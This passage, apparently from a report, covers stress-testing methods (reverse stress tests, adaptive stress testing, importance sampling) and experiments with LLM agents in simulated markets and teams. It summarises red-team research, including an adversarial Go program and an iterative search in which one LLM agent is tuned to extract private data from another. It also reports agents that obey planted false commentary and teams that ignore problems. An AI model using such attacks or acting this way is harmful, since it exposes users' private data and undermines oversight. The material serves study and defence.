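| Sell portfolios or other assets | 40% |

Forty per cent of the 110 banks, or 44, planned to sell assets in a crisis. The ECB considered many of the plans reasonable individually, but warned that they might work less well if many banks carried them out at once. Half of the banks would also cut new business, which could deepen the recession that many of them had assumed. The published results don't include a second round, in which these sales lower prices and the banks respond again. But they show a supervisor where such a round should start, which no single bank could have worked out from its own test.

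### How far the method escapes the past

Supporters say reverse testing frees testers from relying on past shocks. Breuer and colleagues make this claim for systematic search because it covers every combination of factors within the limit, including those that have never occurred. The claim is partly right, since a tester who starts from a failed bank does not have to guess whether a war, a tariff or a software fault will come first. The franc loans also show that a search can find a danger a sensible person would miss.

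But testers still use past data to decide what is plausible. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) proposes choosing the combination of shocks that best fits both the loss and the historical relationships among the factors. Those relationships can break down in a crisis. A search limited to moves that looked plausible in early 2007 would almost certainly have excluded the later jump in the premium that banks charged one another on three-month loans. The ECB's staff also based their target on history, choosing 3 points because European banking systems that lost capital in a given year had typically lost about 2.25 to 2.5 points.

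Experts could judge plausibility instead of relying on data, but their judgments would be hard to check. Grünbichler (2026), in *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, argues that only a market could establish what insurance against geopolitical losses should cost, and that no such market exists.

Firms can also choose a failure that makes them look safe. In the first example, x = 0, y = 5 causes the same loss of 5 as x = 2, y = 1 but is about 22,000 times less likely, so a firm that presents only this scenario will seem very safe. A supervisor can guard against this by asking for the nearest failure and several alternatives, and by comparing similar firms. It also helps to attach fewer consequences to the result. The ECB said its test would not change the capital guidance it gives banks, although weaknesses in how a bank ran the test could still affect its capital requirement.

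A cheap remedy that works against many triggers, such as the hourly cap on AI agents' transfers, may be worth adopting without the ranking. For a costly remedy, such as a large increase in capital, a supervisor needs at least a rough probability.

Most of these methods search for a set of shocks to a few factors. When a failure depends on the order of hundreds of actions, testers need algorithms that search sequences of events.

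## Automated search for worst cases in simulated systems

Two aircraft flying towards each other may pass safely or nearly collide, depending on when each pilot turns, climbs or responds to a warning. Even a 50-second encounter has too many possible sequences of actions to try one by one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used an algorithm to search for the most likely sequence that ends in a near miss.

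### How the search works

The tester needs a simulator that contains the systems under test and the random influences on them, which Lee and colleagues call disturbances. A disturbance might be a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pilot's decision to turn. The tester specifies how likely each disturbance is and what counts as failure. The search then repeats four steps:

1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation.
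2. At each moment the algorithm chooses the disturbances, and the simulated systems react to them and to one another.
3. The run ends in failure or reaches a time limit.
4. The algorithm receives a score and uses it to choose disturbances in later runs.

The aim is to

maximise log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T), provided that the run ends in failure.

Here x₁ is the disturbance at the first step, x_T is the disturbance at the last, and p is the probability of each disturbance given the situation at that moment. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the most likely path to failure has the highest total. The algorithm also receives a bonus if the run ends in failure, and otherwise a penalty that depends on how far the run was from failing. For aircraft, this is measured by the smallest distance between them during the run, so the algorithm can improve before it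 has found a near miss.

Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error which choices lead to a high total score. Lee and colleagues used tree search, which stores the choices tried so far as branching paths and divides new runs between branches that scored well and branches it has hardly explored.

The algorithm can work without access to the system's internals. It can choose the seeds, the numbers that set the simulator's random number generator, instead of choosing each disturbance directly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that this avoids the need to control every part of a complicated simulator. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the algorithm can return to a promising point in a run and try different seeds from there, and an engineer can replay any failure it finds.

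### Near misses between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or stay level when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system called TCAS. Two aircraft had a near miss if they came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The algorithm controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following the system's advice. The pilots waited a few seconds after receiving advice and then obeyed it.

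| What the algorithm looked for | Encounters searched | Simulated runs per encounter | Encounters with a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses between two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| Near misses among three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Near misses with ACAS X that TCAS avoids | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
| Near misses with TCAS that ACAS X avoids | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

Random sampling found no near misses when Lee and colleagues gave it the same computing time on 100 two-aircraft encounters. The 18 per cent in the table is not the risk of a near miss, because the algorithm was designed to cause one. Testers still need random sampling to estimate the risk. In separate simulations of about 6 million encounters, which Lee and colleagues cite, the risk was 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS.

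Some of the three-aircraft near misses were interaction failures in the strict sense. The collision-avoidance systems exchange messages in pairs so that two aircraft do not both climb or both descend. With three aircraft, one may receive conflicting messages from the other two, in which case it normally stays level while they fly around it. In these near misses, all three received conflicting messages and the same advice, so none moved out of the way. No number of two-aircraft tests could reveal this. The developers already knew of the problem, but the algorithm found it without guidance on where to look.

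In another case, the older system and the pilots formed a feedback loop. TCAS advised one aircraft to climb and the other to descend, but the aircraft had swapped heights by the time the pilots responded, so the advice brought them closer together. TCAS then reversed its advice, and the same thing happened again. ACAS X avoided the near miss by giving its advice slightly earlier and not changing it.

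### When the adversary controls too much

An algorithm that controls enough disturbances can make almost any system fail. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into another car's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid the crash, so it reveals little about the system under test.

The likelihood term is meant to deal with this. Suppose a market receives a random push up or down every minute for 50 minutes. The pushes are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent, and a total fall of 5 per cent counts as failure. An adversary can always cause this fall by choosing a downward push of 0.1 per cent every minute. Each push looks ordinary, but 50 in a row are extraordinary. In the market of 400 agents from the earlier worked example, the selling loop multiplies every push by five, so much smaller pushes are enough:

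| Market | Downward push needed each minute | Log-probability lost, compared with no pushes | Chance of a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.1% | 25 | 1 in 1.3 trillion |
| 400 agents | 0.02% | 1 | 1 in 13 |

An algorithm rewarded only for causing a failure would report a failure in both markets. The likelihood term lets the tester see that only the second market is in serious danger.

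This works only if the tester's probabilities are right. Several of the aircraft near misses required a pilot to accelerate suddenly towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues think such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model implies, because the simulator left out the early alert that real pilots receive about nearby traffic. The search therefore exaggerated the danger in these cases.

It can also understate the danger. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent, but one piece of bad news can push a market down for 50 minutes. The same problem arises if the tester treats the 20 agents that share a model in the earlier example as independent. Their joint panic occurs in 1 scenario out of 100, so it should lose 4.6 points of log-probability in total. Instead it loses 4.6 for each agent, or 92 in total, and the algorithm would then steer away from the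 herding that the tester most needs to find.

Comparing two systems is another way to screen out unavoidable failures. If an encounter ends in a near miss with TCAS but not with ACAS X, the near miss was avoidable. A regulator could similarly search for market crashes that a circuit breaker prevents, and then for crashes that it causes.

### From a worst case to a probability

The most likely failure may account for only a small part of the total risk, so *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) says that falsification methods, including adaptive stress testing, tend to settle on a single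 failure and leave others unexplored.

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a rare failure without millions of runs. Suppose a system fails once in a million runs, and the tester alters it so that it fails half the time. The tester then weights each failure by the probability of that run in the original system divided by its probability in the altered one. If 1,000 altered runs produce 500 failures with an average weight of 2 in a million, the estimate is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or 1 in a million.

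Researchers have recently applied this idea to language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrects its estimate for the change. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also samples from altered versions of a model and points out that a one-in-a-billion failure could still happen many times if a billion people run agents continuously. Both estimate how often one model fails on a given prompt, not how often a group of agents fails.

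The method is hard to extend to groups because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all the choices in it. Suppose 20 agents make 50 choices each, and each choice multiplies the run's weight by 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. Two runs picked at random would differ in weight by more than a hundredfold about 30 per cent of the time, so a few runs could dominate the estimate.

### Cars and board games

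*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists many other search methods, including genetic algorithms, which combine and vary the best attempts. In 2018 Mark Koren and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to a simulated car approaching pedestrians at a crossing. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning found collisions that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and it needed fewer simulations.

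In games, the disturbance can be another player. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games, although it played Go badly by ordinary standards. It won by steering KataGo into positions where KataGo blundered. The method also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts could copy it. KataGo had played millions of games against itself without correcting this weakness, so a long record of success against similar opponents is poor evidence of how a system will respond to an unusual one.

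### Groups of language-model agents

Searches for failures among LLM agents, programs that use a large language model to choose their actions, are newer and smaller. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) simulated three agents that communicate through email and other applications. The first agent gives private information to the second, and the third tries to get it from the second. Another language model reads records of earlier runs and rewrites the third agent's instructions to get more of the information. It then rewrites the second agent's instructions to protect the information better, and the cycle repeats.

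Each search for a better attack took about 400 runs per scenario. Zhang and Yang searched on five scenarios and then adapted the results to 100 others. They scored each run from 0 per cent, if nothing leaked, to 100 per cent, if everything leaked in the second agent's first action:

| Stage | Five scenarios used in the search | 100 other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 3.4% | 31.2% |
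| After the first attack search | 76.0% | 49.4% |
| After the first defence search | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| After the second attack search | 42.2% | 17.6% |
| After the second defence search | 7.1% | 2.9% |

A tester who stopped after the first defence search would have seen a leak score of 2.5 per cent and might have declared the agents safe. One more search raised the score to 42.2 per cent. Zhang and Yang found it hard to improve the attack a third time, but a better attack may still exist.

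The attacks transferred only partly to other scenarios and models. The second scored 17.6 per cent on the other scenarios, or 32.4 per cent when the model adapting it also saw which adaptations had worked best. The score on the original five scenarios fell from 42.2 to 6.8 per cent when GPT-4.1 replaced the smaller GPT-4.1 mini as the agent guarding the information. But the attack succeeded in three of five trials with a newer model, GPT-5.1, using a real browser and email account. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the weakness also exists outside the simulator.

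Zhang and Yang's third agent is malicious, but many interaction failures need no attacker. In *FLARE*, Hui, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in 16 small open-source programs in which several agents cooperate on tasks such as making videos. They used fuzzing, which means running a program many times with varied settings. Their tool changes the model behind an agent, how random its answers are or the order in which agents start, and favours changes that produce new behaviour.

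They found 56 failures besides ordinary crashes. At most 15 were interaction failures, in which agents acted in the wrong order or the program stopped too early or too late. In one program, a rule stopped any agent from speaking twice in a row, so an agent could not announce that the work was finished and the program looped. Most of the other 41 were mistakes by a single agent, such as analysing property in Milan instead of Rome.

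FLARE covered 96.9 per cent of the paths between agents that it had identified as valid. When Hui and colleagues ran it with Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-4.1, coverage fell to 90.6 per cent, but the number of failures it found rose to 67. They attribute the increase to Gemini's better understanding of what the programs were supposed to do. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that few failures remain, since a tool can trigger a failure without detecting it.

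These searches have no equivalent of the likelihood term, partly because nobody has good data on how often agents meet each situation. *X-AgentRed* (2026), which tests one agent at a time across 30 simulated online services, uses a plausibility check instead. It generates 250 scenarios for each agent and counts a harmful outcome only if two language models agree that the conditions are plausible and the user's requests innocent. This removes some far-fetched cases, but a plausible case could still occur anywhere from once a day to once a century. *CART* (2026), which compares adaptive search with replaying fixed test cases on language models, warns against inferring how common a category of failure is in the real world from how often its search tests that category.

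Failures can also disappear or return when developers release a new model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment, built by hand rather than found by search, in which three agents received incompatible instructions for the same software. Each model was tested in 120 runs. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A tester would have to repeat a search for each new model and for mixtures of models.

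### Failures outside the search

A search that finds a failure gives the tester a concrete example and the path that led to it. If the search finds nothing, the failure may not exist or the algorithm may have missed it, as Lee and colleagues note about the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which their search found no near miss. The 3/p rule for clean trials does not apply, because the runs are not a random sample. Formal verification can prove that a failure is impossible in a mathematical model of a system, but it usually requires a much simpler model.

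A search algorithm also needs a signal that it is getting closer to a failure. In a simulation of aircraft, that signal can be the distance between them, and in a simulated market it can be a price. Zhang and Yang found that many proposed attacks leaked nothing, which gave the search no signal to follow. Like an agent-based model, a search can't find failures that the simulator's rules exclude. It also ignores any that the tester's definition of failure leaves out. For example, a search for wrong answers or crashes would not have flagged the message board that OpenAI's agents built.

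*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that failures among several agents are hard to demonstrate in laboratories, and recommends combining theory, simulation, adversarial attacks and field tests. Searching a simulation of realistic size takes a lot of computation. Testers can split a large problem into smaller ones, but splitting the three-aircraft encounters into pairs would have removed the conflict among the messages. Tests on small groups can also miss failures that appear in larger ones. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that Gemini's strategies for sharing a common resource held up in small groups but failed catastrophically in large ones. With a fixed amount of computation, simulating more agents leaves fewer runs to search for failures.

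## Experiments with AI agents in simulated markets and teams

Rule-based traders in a simulation can do only what their modeller allows, so several groups of researchers have put language models into simulated markets, where the models read a description of the situation and decide what to do. Some results suggest that AI agents would make markets calmer, while others suggest that a few hundred of them could crash a market. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments differ in whether the agents share the same information and in how their decisions move the price.

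### Copying others and reading the same news

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used four LLMs as traders to repeat a herding experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run in London with 32 finance professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees the price and the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A market maker starts the price at 50 and adjusts it after each trade. In this experiment, herding means only that a trader ignores the private signal and does what most earlier traders did.

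In one version of the experiment, the price fully reflects what earlier trades reveal, so copying those trades is never profitable. In another, the market maker is unsure whether the traders know anything and adjusts the price slowly, so copying is sometimes profitable.

| Version | Behaviour | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price adjusts fully | Followed the private signal | 46% | 61% |
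| Price adjusts fully | Traded the same way whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| Price adjusts slowly | Followed the private signal | 51% | 97% |
| Price adjusts slowly | Traded the same way whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

The agents in the 9 per cent traded against the majority, so they were not herding either. In nearly two-thirds of their written explanations, they valued the asset from their signal alone. In one case, a run of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52. An agent with a bad signal calculated that the asset was worth 30 and bought it. The earlier sales were also evidence, and including them gives a value of about 7. The agent made a poor trade, but in a real market this mistake would help to stop a fall in prices.

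When the price adjusted slowly, copying would have been profitable in over a third of decisions, but the agents never copied. Hansen and Lee then told them in the prompt when copying would be profitable. The agents copied in 47 per cent of decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 in the experiment's currency. Copying was now profitable in 82 per cent of decisions, probably because each copied trade extended the run of one-sided trades while the price lagged behind. Prompts that only cast the agents as professional traders who maximise profit changed little. Hansen and Lee treat the explicit prompt as a stand-in for a financial firm's tuning, but it told the agents when copying would be profitable, which no firm would know.

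The experiment is good evidence that these models did not imitate one another by default, but much weaker evidence that AI agents will not all sell at once. Each agent had its own signal, so agents that followed their signals often did different things. If 400 agents read the same bad news and act on it, they all sell, though none is herding in Hansen and Lee's sense.

### A run on a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, studied AI investors who can withdraw from a fund early. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them must choose between redeeming now and staying. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so each withdrawal hurts the investors who remain:

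payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here W is the number of investors who redeem, and θ measures the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 when nobody redeems but only 0.79 when 29 others do. An investor should always redeem if θ is below 0.5 and always stay if it is above about 0.77. Between those values, the right choice depends on what the others do.

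Some of the AI investors used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning investor keeps a running score for each action and updates it after every round:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest payoff

When the payoff was certain, these investors all redeemed if θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed if it was higher. Anand and colleagues then made the fund risky, so that it paid out with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing. The average payoff was unchanged, and theory predicts the same choices. Instead, the investors redeemed en masse at θ values up to roughly 0.85, even though staying was clearly better.

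For example, if θ is 0.8 and nobody redeems, staying pays 1.6 on average. Suppose an investor's score for staying has reached 1.6, and the fund then fails five times in a row. The score falls to 1.6 × 0.9⁵, or 0.94, which is less than the 1 from redeeming, so the investor switches. The chance of five failures in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but training lasts 500,000 rounds. After switching, the investor learns what staying would have paid only through random experiments, which become rarer over time. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

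The other investors were copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that received a written description of the game. They worked out the average payoff correctly, and the risk of failure hardly affected their choices. But agents that share a model do not always act alike. In the middle range, 30 copies with identical prompts disagreed. Some assumed that the others would stay, some that they would leave, and some prepared for the worst. Anand and colleagues had set the model's randomness to zero, so tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change its reasoning.

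When each copy instead received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, all the copies reasoned the same way, looking for a cut-off below which to redeem. Their withdrawals then closely matched the theory. To predict a run, a supervisor would therefore need to know what kind of AI the investors use and what information they receive, as well as the state of the fund.

### Errors that do not average out

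In a large market, traders' unrelated mistakes can cancel out, because some traders pay too much and others too little. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) calculated how much error remains when the mistakes are related, in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*.

Suppose each of N agents makes an error that is zero on average and has variance σ² (the average squared error), and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error adds up N terms for the agents' own errors and N(N − 1) terms for pairs of agents:

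[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The part divided by N shrinks as more agents join. The other part, ρσ², stays the same however many there are. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48:

| Agents | Variance of the average error if independent | With a correlation of 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
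| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.00021 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | 0.000021 | 0.0100 |

To measure how correlated the models' trading was, the researchers gave seven LLMs 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained and compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models traded more alike, and a regression on capability and shared developer explained about half of the variation in similarity between pairs. Sharing a developer had no detectable effect. If this holds generally, firms can't avoid correlated trading simply by buying models from different developers.

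The 21 pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would, because each model appears in six of them. Ross and colleagues' measure includes any response to trends or analysts' opinions, which is not always an error in the everyday sense. Two good models may agree because both interpreted the analysts' opinions sensibly.

Ross and colleagues then placed LLM traders in a simulated market alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. As they replaced more of the random traders with LLMs, the price followed the value more closely. Agreement among the LLMs helped here because what they agreed on was correct.

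The result reversed when every agent read eight comments each round falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In a market of only LLMs, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the value fell from 100 per cent with neutral comments to between 42 and 68 per cent with false ones, depending on the model.

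The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measures obedience rather than poor judgement. Each condition had only three runs. Ross and colleagues varied the share of LLMs in the market rather than the number of agents, so they did not test the floor's main prediction there. The experiment does show that a shared source of information can make agents that otherwise steady a market disrupt it.

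### One headline and 400 agents

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured the agents' behaviour separately from simulating a market. They first asked three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) what they would do with 300 shares in 108 situations. In half of these, the model also read an unsourced report that the company was under investigation over its accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they read the report, and Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases, usually the whole holding.

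Without the report, the models behaved differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a steep price fall if it was already losing money. Gemini sometimes did the same, but it also bought after falls when it had just acquired its shares. In the selling loop, f is therefore zero for Luna and positive for DeepSeek, and for Gemini it depends on the circumstances.

Wang and Saxena then simulated hundreds of agents that made these choices with the measured frequencies. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, the time that a popular open-source trading program needed. Other traders bought when the price was below 100, the asset's true value. The table gives the average of the deepest falls over 50 runs:

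| Shock | No agents | 400 Luna agents | 400 DeepSeek agents | 400 Gemini agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Large crash that starts elsewhere | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

The 400 agents together own 120,000 shares. The seller in the middle row sells the same number, but the price falls by only 2.6 per cent. The headline causes a much larger fall because the agents sell within about four minutes, faster than bargain hunters can buy. The risk of a large fall also rises abruptly with the number of agents. With DeepSeek, the price fell by at least 5 per cent in 2 per cent of runs with 100 agents, 30 per cent with 150, 92 per cent with 200 and every run with 300 or more.

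The headline crash resembles the faulty CrowdStrike update in one respect, because each agent would have sold regardless of what the others did. The DeepSeek agents deepened the outside crash from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent, which is an interaction failure in the strict sense, because they sold in response to a fall that their own sales were making worse. Luna's agents left that crash unchanged but caused one when they read the headline. A model can therefore pass a test of how it reacts to prices and still fail a test of how it reacts to news.

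American exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its average price over the last five minutes. This pause never began in 300 headline runs, because the agents sold slowly enough that the average fell along with the price. It worked better against the outside crash, where it limited the fall to 12.9 per cent with 400 DeepSeek agents. A rule that froze the agents' orders after a sharp one-minute fall, without consulting the language model, cut the headline crash from about 9.6 to 1.1 per cent.

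Most of these runs used a table of recorded choices rather than live models, which could have hidden a change in the models' behaviour as the crash developed. To check this, Wang and Saxena had Luna make each decision live during the ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, the same as with the table.

The simulated market is thinly traded. In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is roughly 1 per cent of the AI trading accounts that the brokerage Robinhood reported in September 2026, though all 1,500 would have to own the same stock and act on the same model's decisions.

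### Bubbles that depend on the mix

Agents can also push prices up without any false news. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 LLMs in a market where the agents only forecast the price. (This is Maxime Saxena, while Nitesh Saxena worked on the headline experiment.) Each market had six agents and lasted 50 rounds, and the forecasts determined the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

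The asset pays 3 a round and the interest rate is 5 per cent, so its true value is 3/0.05, or 60. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all mistakenly forecast 100, the price is 98.1, close to what they forecast.

In the original experiment, published in 2008, five of six groups of people produced a bubble. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. When all six agents used the same model, four of the 15 models produced bubbles in every run, one did so in 40 per cent of runs, and ten never did.

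The researchers then combined six different models in one market. Among copies of themselves, two of the models always produced bubbles and the other four never did. The mixed market produced a bubble in 52 per cent of 50 runs, which differed only by chance. In some of the runs with bubbles, the first 25 rounds were fairly calm. A tester who had run each model only among its own copies would have seen six consistent results and had no way to predict how the mixed market would behave.

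The agents' ability to adapt explains part of it. In a market with only its own copies, Gemini 3 Flash always forecast exactly 60. When Saxena and colleagues put it with five trend-following agents, it began to predict the others' forecasts and act on them. It earned more than they did, and the bubbles rose and burst faster. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following trends in the same position, but more cautiously, and the bubbles rose more slowly. Both models would have appeared stabilising if tested only with their own copies.

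This is one of many possible mixtures. Markets with five trend-following agents and one other agent produced a bubble every time, so mixing models does not always make the outcome uncertain.

### Prompts, memory and timing

Small changes in wording can alter these results. Hansen and Lee first used white for a good signal and blue for a bad one. When they switched to red for good and green for bad, a quarter of all decisions were plain errors, all made by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which bought on every bad signal and sold on every good one. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. Anand and colleagues found that fewer LLM investors redeemed when the prompt described the same game without mentioning money or funds.

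Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran auctions among AI traders using 14 models and found that the agents tended to expect recent price rises to continue, as human investors often do. Deliberately changing the prompts to discourage such habits made bubbles smaller, and encouraging them made bubbles larger. A firm's private instructions to its agents could therefore matter as much as its choice of model, and a supervisor who tests the model with a standard prompt would miss their effect.

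Models may also recognise the scenario. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that briefly sank American share prices. Wang and Saxena showed the post to Gemini, which sold in 28 per cent of cases and mostly dismissed the report as a known hoax. When they replaced Barack Obama's name in the post with "the President", it sold in 96 per cent. Replaying famous crashes can therefore make an agent look much more careful than it would be in a new crash. Saxena and colleagues also found that several of the more advanced models recognised the 2008 experiment, and Gemini sometimes cited the price formula, which was not in the prompt.

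The market's rules matter too. Wang and Saxena's agents all worked on a four-minute cycle. When each agent instead had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the share of runs in which the headline crashed the market fell from 100 to 13 per cent with 400 agents, but was still 97 per cent with 600. Doubling the strength of the bargain hunters eliminated the crash with 200 agents but not with 400. Mixing the three models hardly helped, because all three sold on the headline. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the outside crash deepened to 35.9 per cent.

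These dependencies make it hard to say whether AI agents in general would calm or disrupt markets, but they can more easily serve as a list of conditions to measure. The central banks' main project, BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), also aims to measure such conditions. Run with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, it places LLM portfolio managers in a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. It examines how the agents interpret information, divide their money and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less correlated. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results.

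### Teams and shared resources

Similar failures occur where there is no market price. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a traffic experiment in which agents received the same warning about what other drivers would do. The agents kept avoiding the less crowded road, while people spread out. Of 240 people, 129 averaged less than an hour per journey, but no agent did. Each agent's response to the warning would have been reasonable if the others had ignored it, but they all responded the same way because they shared a model.

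Agents can also fail together because each serves a different person. *Worse Together* (2026) tested this in 77 scenarios where users' requests competed for a shared resource. Groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when a single agent coordinated all the requests. The single agent's better results show that the tasks themselves were not too hard for the AI.

*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studied diffusion of responsibility, in which an agent that would prevent a harm when working alone fails to do so in a team. On software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did. This suggests that the agents could recognise the problems and that the failures came from how the team was organised.

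### What a test of one agent would have missed

Tests of single agents would have found some of the failures in these experiments. Such a test can reveal that an agent sells on an unsourced headline or accepts false commentary. The Q-learning investors' aversion to a rare loss also comes from the way each of them learns, so a test of one investor in a risky fund would probably have found it. Anand and colleagues tested single investors only in a fund that always paid. Both types redeemed and stayed at almost exactly the right times, so these tests did not reveal how differently they would behave in a group of 30.

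Other failures appear only when many agents act together. Many investors use a stop-loss, a rule that sells a holding once it has lost a set amount, and for one investor it usually works as intended. Wang and Saxena gave their agents a stop-loss at 3 per cent. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, the price then fell by more than half, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits. In a test of one agent, the stop-loss would have looked like a safeguard. Replacing it with a rule that stopped agents from trading after the same loss prevented the collapse.

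The best-controlled comparison comes from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), in which groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. Each agent's prompt included a number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and different for each agent in others. Across all groups, the two conditions used the same set of prompts. Agents running a model called Sol sent almost the same number of requests to one resource in both conditions, 160 of 216 with shared numbers and 158 with different ones. But groups with a shared number completed 5.1 jobs on average, and none completed all eight. Groups with different numbers averaged 7.3, and nine of the 24 completed all eight. Gemini showed a similar gap, while a third model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition.

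A tester who ran those 216 prompts one at a time would have found no difference between the two conditions. The tester would have needed to record which choices the agents made together, as well as how often they made each one, to detect the difference.

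## How to validate a simulation of a failure that has never happened

Modellers prefer to validate a simulation by comparing its results with what happened. A weather forecaster can do this within a day, and after a few hundred forecasts can work out how far to trust the method. Nobody can do this for a crash among hundreds of AI traders, because no market has had one. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, the price fell by about 9.6 per cent when 400 simulated agents read a fake headline, but no real event can show whether 2 or 40 per cent would have been more accurate.

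### The case against validation

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. They had in mind models of rock and groundwater, such as those the American government used to judge whether nuclear waste would stay safely buried at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They thought the same was no doubt true of many economic and AI models.

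Unlike a mathematical proof, whose premises contain everything that affects the conclusion, a model of the world is an open system. It depends on incomplete measurements and on assumptions that may be wrong. If its forecast fails, the modellers may not know which assumption to blame. Even if the forecast succeeds, a different model might have given the same result, or two errors might have cancelled out.

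The selling loop shows how this can happen. Suppose one modeller believes each of 400 agents sells two shares for every 1 per cent fall, and each share sold lowers the price by 0.001 per cent. Another believes each agent sells only one share, which lowers the price by 0.002 per cent. Both get an f of 0.002, and both correctly reproduce a 5 per cent shock that grew to 25 per cent. A regulator then asks what would happen if no agent could sell more than one share for every 1 per cent fall. The total fall shrinks to 8.3 per cent in the first model but stays at 25 per cent in the second.

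Modellers often tune a model on one part of their data and test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues observed that the model usually does badly on the test, so the modellers adjust it again and the test becomes more tuning. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy". They also cite a review of five studies that compared old forecasts with what happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, usually because the modellers had misunderstood the system or conditions had changed. Oreskes (1998) later argued in *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models* that nobody can demonstrate how well a model of a complex natural system predicts before people use it.

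### Good enough for a purpose

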